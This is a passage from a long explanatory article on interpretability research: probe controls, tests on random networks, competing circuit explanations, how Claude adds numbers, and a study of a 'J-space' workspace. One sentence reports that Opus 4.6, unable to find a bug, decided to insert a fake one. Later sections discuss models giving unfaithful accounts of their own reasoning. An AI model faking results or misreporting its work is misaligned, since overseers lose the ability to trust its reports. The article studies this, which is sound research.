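The other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly found that the chip's registers, which store small amounts of data, affect another store called the accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A third method condensed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing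 memory. The matches were real but fell far short of explaining how the chip carries out a program.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a microprocessor, and a language model isn't one either. They also suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a game. The network that adds modulo 113 comes close to doing that, which may be one reason its explanation is much more complete than those of larger models.

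### When the probe does the work

A probe can succeed because the activations contain the information or because the probe has learned the task itself. To separate these possibilities, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on made-up labels. The real task was to read from the activations of ELMo, another early language model, which of 45 parts of speech each word was. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

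selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real labels, but it could have memorised most of the answers. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the extra layer to ten units, accuracy hardly changed and selectivity rose to 16.6.

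Selectivity is a useful warning but a poor measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The control task requires little more than the identity of each word, which the activations contain.

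Researchers still use such controls but now adapt them to the alternative explanation they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning will help it answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were detecting more than position.

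### Readable features in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and if each has a 5% chance of appearing to respond by chance, 10,000 regions will produce about 500 false discoveries. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for these false discoveries.

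*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that produces an explanation for a system known to have no relevant mechanism. For a language model, that system is a copy with random parameters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. They used a separate language model to generate a description of each feature from the texts that most activated it, then tested whether that same model could use the description to identify which words activated the feature.

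In many settings, the descriptions for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of every token, so that two appearances of the same word had nothing in common, and the scores fell almost to chance.

This suggests that the readable features come from the words in the input. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same word in much the same way each time. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "papers" or "trainers", and a description that mentions the word will score well. The feature is in the activations, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

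When Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, the spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features stood for more abstract things. In the random networks, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. The researchers therefore leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, but their result shows that a high average readability score can't establish this.

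*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on a number of random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none of them matches the trained network, and 10/101, or about 0.1, if nine do. The test gave three different results:

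- Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing in every layer of BERT, but in no layer did they clearly beat probes on random networks.
- Probes for parts of speech clearly beat the random networks only in the middle layers.
- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation using only the numbers that first represent each place name in a small Pythia model. After random layers this fell to about 38%, while the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

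The other layers may still contain the information, despite the first two results. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and random layers preserve that identity. A probe's accuracy on the random network measures how much it can read without any learned processing, so only accuracy above that level can count as evidence of what training added. Othello-GPT passes this check, since the probes with an extra layer did far better on the trained network than on a random one.

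### Several explanations for one network

Even if an explanation passes all these tests, another that is incompatible with it might pass them too. Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable when no amount of the available kind of evidence can single out one answer.

An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has three units. Units A and B both copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output unit is on if A or B is on, so the output always equals the input. A researcher looking for the circuit, the part of the network that performs the task, might switch off B and find that the output is still right. This would suggest that A is the circuit. Switching off A instead would suggest that B is the circuit.

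| Explanation | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced on | Input 0, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple and both wrong. Forcing the units on one at a time rules out both wrong explanations. This test works because the network is so small that it is obvious which interventions to try.

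Researchers who agree on the circuit may still disagree about what its units represent. For example, an invented network is meant to answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its first neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ and its second x₁ + 2x₂. The rest of the network adds the two values and answers 1 if the total is between 1.5 and 4.5.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
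| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

One researcher treats the first neuron as on when its value is at least 1 and the second as on only when its value is 3. The first neuron then detects that at least one input is 1, and the second that both are. Another researcher treats each neuron as on when its value is at least 2, so the first neuron copies the first input and the second neuron copies the second. In both accounts the network answers 1 when exactly one neuron is on, and both give the right answer for all four inputs. But they differ on where the network combines the inputs, which happens in the neurons in the first account and only at the output in the second.

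Activation patching can help test both accounts by combining each of the first neuron's four possible values with each of the second's, which gives 16 cases. For example, with both inputs at 0, we can replace the first neuron's value with the 1 it would have had for inputs 0 and 1. The total is then 1 and the network answers 0. The second researcher predicts this answer, but the first predicts 1. The first account is right in 12 of the 16 cases and the second in 14, so the second is the better approximation, but neither describes exactly what the network does.

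Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in a network trained on the same task, with two hidden layers of three units. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. Each could be labelled with logical operations in an average of 536 consistent ways, giving 45,543 labellings in total. They also took two candidate procedures and looked for groups of units that, after patching, behaved exactly as each procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure. So patching can't always show which explanation is right, even when every test comes out perfectly.

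The problem grew with the size of the network. The typical number of labelled circuits rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These were tiny networks with simple tasks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different.

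### Maps that can match anything

So far, each label has applied to a fixed group of units. But a language model may spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers often let a label apply to a combination of activations instead. They train a translation that turns the activations into a new list of numbers, replace part of that list with numbers from another prompt, translate back and let the model continue. If the model then gives the answer that a proposed procedure would produce, they conclude that the model implements the procedure.

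Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this conclusion is worthless unless the translation is limited. Under fairly mild assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input, a suitable translation exists between any procedure for a task and any network that performs it. The proof doesn't show that training can find that translation, so they also tried to train one. In their test sentences, two people are introduced and one gives something to the other, whom the model should name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the correct answer is Juana. The proposed procedure checks whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then names the other person.

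Pythia models with random parameters matched this procedure in 100% of the tests when the translation was flexible enough, although they couldn't do the task at all. The translation could do the task itself and then find activations that made the rest of the network produce the required name. The match held for new sentences with the same names, but it broke down when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

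One remedy is to allow only linear translations, which form weighted sums. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, how well these translations worked followed the model's own ability much more closely. But a model may store some information in other ways, and a linear method would miss it, as the linear probes for black and white discs did in Othello-GPT. A stricter method produces fewer false discoveries but overlooks more real mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues found no general rule for how strict to be.

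Even a linear method can create the mechanism it seems to discover. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warned that patching a chosen direction may produce the predicted change in output by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which it called an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even explanations most people would accept can count as illusions by that definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method.

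### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe a moving body in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists do not have to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar approach to networks, in which an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model.

This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations predict the same results for every intervention people want to make. They predict different results in the network with two copying units. Someone who believes that only A matters will expect the output to fail when A is removed, but B will still produce it. An engineer who tried to disable the behaviour by removing A would fail. The researcher therefore has to say what the explanation is for and test it on the interventions that purpose involves.

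People who think that a network has one true procedure have a harder task, because they need evidence that rules out the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every remaining explanation instead of picking one. "Either A or B is enough" would have been an accurate report of the first experiments on the copying units.

Several studies from 2026 have looked for this problem in real language models, with mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits with different parts did the same job and could replace one another, so the disagreement there is only about which of several equivalent parts to list. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits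 Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Smaller or different groups that also sufficed were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

A researcher can also make a circuit look more informative than it is by reporting it at only one level of detail. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are much the same across examples of a task, but they are also nearly the same across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

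### What would count as proof?

No single test can deal with all these problems, but researchers can combine several that have different weaknesses.

| Safeguard | Mistakes it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on untrained networks | Patterns that come from the text or the method | Which of several explanations fits the trained network |
| Write down the prediction before the intervention | Stories adjusted to suit the result | Wrong explanations that happen to predict correctly |
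| Test on new kinds of input | Labels that hold for one collection of text, and translations that memorised their examples | Inputs that nobody has tried |
| Compare with simpler explanations | Elaborate accounts of an ordinary effect | Rivals that are equally simple |
| Plant a known mechanism and look for it | Methods that miss mechanisms or invent them | Whether real models resemble the planted case |

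Predictions made in advance are most valuable when the analyst has many choices. Seven choices with two options each give 128 possible analyses, and an analyst who sees all the results can publish the most attractive one. Psychologists faced this problem when many of their published findings failed to hold up in repeat experiments, and they responded partly by registering their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. A prediction should also be one that rival explanations don't make. For example, "only A matters" and "both A and B matter" predict the same result when A is forced on, so a test that separates them should force B on instead.

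In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes, the researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the "green" feature just makes the word "green" more likely wherever the feature is active. They ruled this out by adding the feature on tokens other than the line break. An untrained model would have been useless as a control because it can't write a couplet. The results on new poems showed that the effect wasn't limited to one example, but they didn't exclude other mechanisms that might also help choose the last word.

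The explanation of the network that adds modulo 113 has passed even stricter tests, yet researchers still disagree about whether such networks use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. People can rely on the finding that these networks use waves of a few frequencies even while researchers disagree about how the networks combine those waves.

Testing a method on a planted mechanism is the most direct way to check it, and methods have both passed and failed such tests. Heap and colleagues made artificial activations by combining 512 known features in lists of 256 numbers, with about five features active at a time. With a suitable penalty, a sparse autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly. This shows that the method can work when its assumptions are true, but the researchers could easily recognise the right penalty only because they already knew the features.

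*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit was fully known. When models had to predict its neural activity from past activity alone, assuming that the activity would stay the same gave the smallest error. Researchers who chose a model by that error would have passed over the true mechanism, even if it had been among the candidates.

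## Does a language model solve problems the way people do?

Even when researchers have good evidence for a mechanism, they can disagree about whether it resembles anything in a person. The question is too vague to test as stated, because a model can resemble people in its answers, its mistakes, how it represents a problem or the procedure it follows, and it can resemble them in any one of these ways without the others.

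The table machine and the carrying machine, for example, gave the same answers by different procedures. A computer chip carries as a child does, but in binary, so only the representation differs. A child who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85. A machine that never carries could also get 85, for instance by estimating the sum a little too low, but the shared mistake would be a coincidence.

People also use different methods for the same problem. Many adults add 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1. A researcher therefore has to name one human procedure and a rival to it, then find where their predictions differ. The two may compute different intermediate values, or produce different errors when part of the process is damaged. The researcher then changes the relevant part of the model and checks which prediction was right.

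### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

A person who adds 36 and 59 by the method taught in school has to work out the carry from 6 + 9 before finding the tens digit.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same sum, and Lindsey and colleagues extended the analysis. To find out what a feature responds to, they ran all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, in either order, appears as 200 separate dots.

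The attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. It goes from a feature for a number ending in 9, through a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

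The estimate can be quite rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. A model that works this way needs no separate step for the carry, because the estimate already includes it.

Lindsey and colleagues also changed the last-digit path while the model predicted the year in a citation from the journal *Polymer*. The citation was to volume 36, the volume for 1995 (1959 + 36), and the same feature for 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the feature, but this result doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A more revealing test would replace the feature during 36 + 59 with one for a pair that doesn't carry, such as 0 and 1. The school method would then give 81, while a model with a separate estimate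 near 92 should give 91.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features and the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums because training rewarded right answers. In this case, the model's explanation was much more like a person's than its calculation was.

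The calculation also resembles human arithmetic in some ways. The model has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have, and it uses them in varied settings. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model was reading a table of astronomical measurements and had to predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. A person adding in a hurry might well think "a bit over 90, and it ends in 5".

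### The helix and the bag of heuristics

Two studies of smaller, public models give accounts of addition that sound incompatible. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models such as GPT-J represent a number a by a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A point that goes around a circle while also moving steadily forward traces a corkscrew, or helix, so they called this representation a helix. They concluded that the models add a and b by combining their helices into the helix for a + b, much as the Clock method adds angles.

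On the circle with T = 10, each step is 36°, so the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, each step is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95. A small error in the angle on this circle shifts the answer by several units, but the T = 10 circle can correct it because it gives the last digit.

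In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described the way language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or an operand with a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the highest score because it fits the most patterns. On their account, the model neither memorises whole sums nor follows one general procedure.

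The helix and the heuristics fit together well as descriptions of the parts, since the helix describes how the numbers are laid out and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with that layout. A neuron that responds to results between 90 and 100 can use the straight part of the helix or the largest circle, and one that responds to results ending in 5 can use the circle with ten steps. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to divide the work in the same way.

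The two accounts do conflict if someone claims that a single rule covers every sum. Disabling parts of the network could help test that claim. Blocking the ten-step circle should make the last digit wrong in nearly all sums, while switching off one heuristic should mostly cause errors in the sums that match its pattern. Both predictions could hold for the same network. The remaining disagreement would then be about whether many small rules that use one orderly representation count as an algorithm.

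### One idea in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs combined features for smallness, features for opposites and features for the language of the answer. Of 27 features that the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. The graphs would be expected to have little in common if the model had learned each language separately.

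The researchers could change the operation, the concept and the language separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Replacing the features for the language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The synonym features had to be about four times their usual strength before the model gave a synonym, so the experiment shows that the parts can be changed separately, but not that they normally work at such strengths.

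To see whether this holds more widely, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics with their translations and calculated

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 100 features, and 60 are the same, they share 60 of 140 distinct features, an overlap of 0.43. Translations overlapped much more than unrelated paragraphs did in the middle layers, but only slightly more in the first and last layers, where the model handles the words themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet.

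The model resembles people here in how it represents a concept. Someone who speaks English, French and Chinese needs only one idea of smallness, and the model also seems to have only one. But English is something like the model's default output, whatever the user's language, because the features for saying "large" connect more directly to the English word than to the French or Chinese one.

### Words the model might say

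In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compare language models with people, starting from a theory about the brain. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and a shared workspace whose contents all of them can use. On this theory, we are conscious of whatever is in the workspace, and can talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. We don't need the workspace for things such as keeping our balance.

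The Anthropic researchers looked for information in the model that it could put into words if asked. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Let h be the list of numbers that one layer passes on for one token. Raising one number in h very slightly changes the lists that come out of the last layer and the scores of the words the model might write at that point or later in the text. The slope is the change in the output divided by the change in that number.

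Suppose that raising a number by 0.01 raises the score of "spider" by 0.03 in one text, raises it by 0.01 in another and lowers it by 0.01 in a third. The slopes are 3, 1 and −1, and their average is 1. Averaging matters because a single text mixes a general readiness to say the word with whatever the model happens to be doing there. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts, and over the current and all later positions in each:

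J = average of (change in the final list) / (change in h)

scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here norm rescales the list, and W is the model's table for turning a final list into word scores. The result ranks the words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples and measures influence on the output rather than correlation.

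The lens assigns each token a direction in the activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these directions one could build almost any activation, and the description would be worthless. The researchers therefore allowed only a few at a time, usually up to 25, and only in positive amounts:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₂₅v₂₅

Activations of this form make up the J-space. Its directions run through the same neurons as everything else, so it isn't a separate part of the network, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The readings start to make sense about a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers they are mostly the next word.

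Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some used other models, including Opus 4.6. In one test session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" on the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written any words related to deception.

### What happened when researchers changed the words

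Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but researchers using the lens found it in the middle layers. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word 70% of the time.

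The direction for "spider" might have partly encoded the answer, 8, in which case swapping it would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate word worked about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number of legs it has.

They also compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. For 90 such questions, they built a representation of the unstated step by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside the J-space made up only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space fixed.

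These results are evidence of a step that many people would recognise in their own thinking. The model can also do some tasks without the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and it named Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

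Line lengths gave a similar result. To break lines in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a passage, no character count appeared in its J-space, and changing numbers there did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing the forties to sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. Similarly, people can walk downstairs without counting the steps, but can count them if someone asks.

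Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. With the strongest version of this ablation, scores on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero. Scores barely fell on multiple-choice tests, judgements of grammar and finding an answer in a passage. The model's translations, summaries and analogies became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Scores on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in its text.

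Anthropic's summary for general readers oversimplifies the results by listing the recall of simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The multiple-choice tests fit that claim, but the model's answers to open trivia questions were among those that got much worse.

### A workspace, or just useful words?

Gurnee and colleagues claim that models and people are similar in function, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they describe several differences. A brain can sustain a thought by looping signals, while a model passes each token through its layers once and can continue only by writing another token. A person forgets most of what was in mind a moment ago, but a model's attention can retrieve earlier activations exactly. The J-space consists of words, whereas people also think in pictures and movements. This last difference is hard to assess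 because the lens assigns directions only to tokens, so it couldn't have found anything else.

Of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, are the most enthusiastic. They developed the version of global workspace theory the researchers used, so the result supports their own work, but they also know best what the theory predicts. They expect a sudden switch in the brain, called ignition, in which a faint stimulus either enters the workspace fully or fades away. They thought Anthropic's first draft hadn't shown this. Anthropic's researchers then fed the model blends of two country names. Activations in early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about the start of the workspace layers they settled on one country or the other.

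Human working memory and the J-space are less similar in capacity. A person can hold three or four items in working memory, while about 25 word directions are active in the J-space at once, though many of these belong to the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any time, and one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country they suggested or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. According to the theory, people also need conscious control to hold back an obvious answer, and much less to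 give it. The theory and a simple word-association account predict different effects from this damage, so the test is more informative than a list of resemblances. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between Claude and people, since Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for reasoning and report. A stronger claim is that these form one connected stream, where what is present affects what enters next. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace of the kind global workspace theory describes, which links specialised modules. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the weakest claim and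 only signs of the other two. All the directions came from one method, which selects for influence on later words, so their wide influence doesn't prove that they belong to one system. The original study also found no clearly separate modules, though Butlin and colleagues point out that people may not have such modules either. The study compares a model with a theory of the brain that is itself disputed.

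Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is convinced that models have something like a working memory, but declines to judge whether it is a global workspace. Nanda argues that there are engineering reasons to expect such a memory. If many parts of a network produce the idea of basketball and many others use it, a shared format means they don't need a separate one for each pair. Models and people could then be similar in this respect because they have to solve the same problem, and the similarity could tell us little about what else they share.

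With two junior researchers, Nanda repeated parts of the study on a public model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping words had a weak effect on the model's reports. The researchers reproduced the results on several languages but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model is weaker or they made a mistake. On questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate word, so for this model they couldn't rule out the direct route that the Anthropic team had excluded. Nanda also doubts some of the evidence that models prefer English. Words with the same meaning may have similar directions in every language, and the English ones may rank highest simply because English is more common.

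None of this shows whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on a public model, reaches the same conclusion about the study.

### Bananas and grandmasters

Will Douglas Heaven reported a finding in MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that seems much less human. Researchers at Anthropic had found that Claude uses one mechanism to state that bananas are yellow and another to judge that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. A person would presumably recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the statement, so someone who forgot the colour should also be unable to judge the statement. Claude's two mechanisms could fail separately, so it could say that bananas are yellow and then deny it.

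This would explain why a model sometimes contradicts itself without having changed its mind in any ordinary sense. It also makes it risky to infer what a model "really believes" from one kind of question. Yet people aren't as unified as the comparison assumes. In a condition called blindsight, some patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but can point to objects there better than chance. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a model that uses the length of a line without being able to report it. The banana result shows a division where we wouldn't expect one in a healthy person, but it doesn't show that people have one store of beliefs and models have many.

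The clearest case of a network with concepts that experts lacked is DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which isn't a language model. It learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept the directions that were missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves in new positions more often than before.

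Four players are a very small group, and practice with unusual puzzles might have helped them anyway. But if the result holds, people can learn these concepts, even though they were new to them. "Alien" is then a poor word for the concepts, since it suggests that nobody could learn to think that way. A language model learns from human writing, so its concepts are less likely to differ from human ones, though its later training, which rewards right answers however the model reaches them, is closer to AlphaZero's.

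### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to bring such findings into one scheme in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding.

Conceptual understanding means connecting the many appearances of one thing. The main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge's name, descriptions in several languages and pictures, and reached its highest activity only for that bridge. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

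A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks facts that change. Othello-GPT's record of the board is a simple example. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. The network that adds modulo 113 reached this tier when it replaced its memorised sums with a method that represents numbers as points on circles.

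Someone who thinks that understanding requires awareness, or bodily experience of the things understood, won't accept the scheme's starting point, and no discovery about circuits will change that. For everyone else, the scheme is useful because each tier corresponds to a claim about mechanisms that interventions can test. It also allows one model to be at different tiers for different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms perform a given task and how high a tier they reach, rather than which tier language models as a class belong to.

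They think models differ from people mainly in using many unlike mechanisms in parallel. A model that has learned a rule may still use crude shortcuts alongside it. Lindsey and colleagues found both in a single answer. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. But their graph of the model's computation also showed a shortcut alongside these two steps. A correct answer doesn't show whether the two steps or the shortcut contributed more, so it is a poor guide to how the model will do on questions where the shortcut fails.

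People mix methods too. Most adults remember 7 × 8 but work out 17 × 18. The difference between people and models is probably one of degree, and it makes sense given what each has to work with. A person has little working memory and does one conscious step at a time, so it helps to learn a method such as carrying, which needs only one column at a time. A model can run thousands of small calculations in parallel but has a fixed number of layers to finish them in, so estimating the answer while working out its last digit suits it better than carrying from column to column.

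People and models are more likely to solve a task the same way when there are few efficient ways to do it. For example, it is hard to see how a person or a model could answer new questions about an unnamed animal without first working out which animal it is. When several methods give the right answer, training gives the model no reason to choose the one people use. Even for a single sum, whether a model uses a human method can depend on its instructions. If it writes out 36 + 59 column by column, and its answer depends on what it has written, then it follows the school method in its written work, although it may still compute 6 + 9 in a way that no child learns.

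## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be trusted instead?

Looking inside a model takes specialists, a lot of computing power and access to its parameters. It is much easier to ask the model how it reached an answer, or to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Either would save a lot of work if the account were faithful, meaning that it described the process the model used and didn't merely fit the answer.

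When a model explains an answer it has already given, it generates the explanation the way it generates any other text, and nothing forces it to base the explanation on the steps that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method is an example. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can be part of the computation. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back and run all its layers on it again. But each pass adds only one token to the text, while the activations behind that token contain thousands of numbers, so a lot of the computation can be missing from the chain of thought.

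Training does little to make models explain themselves accurately. They learn to explain from human writing, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Later training doesn't penalize a false account of how the model got its answer unless the graders check the reasoning as well as the answer.

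### Hints that models use and don't mention

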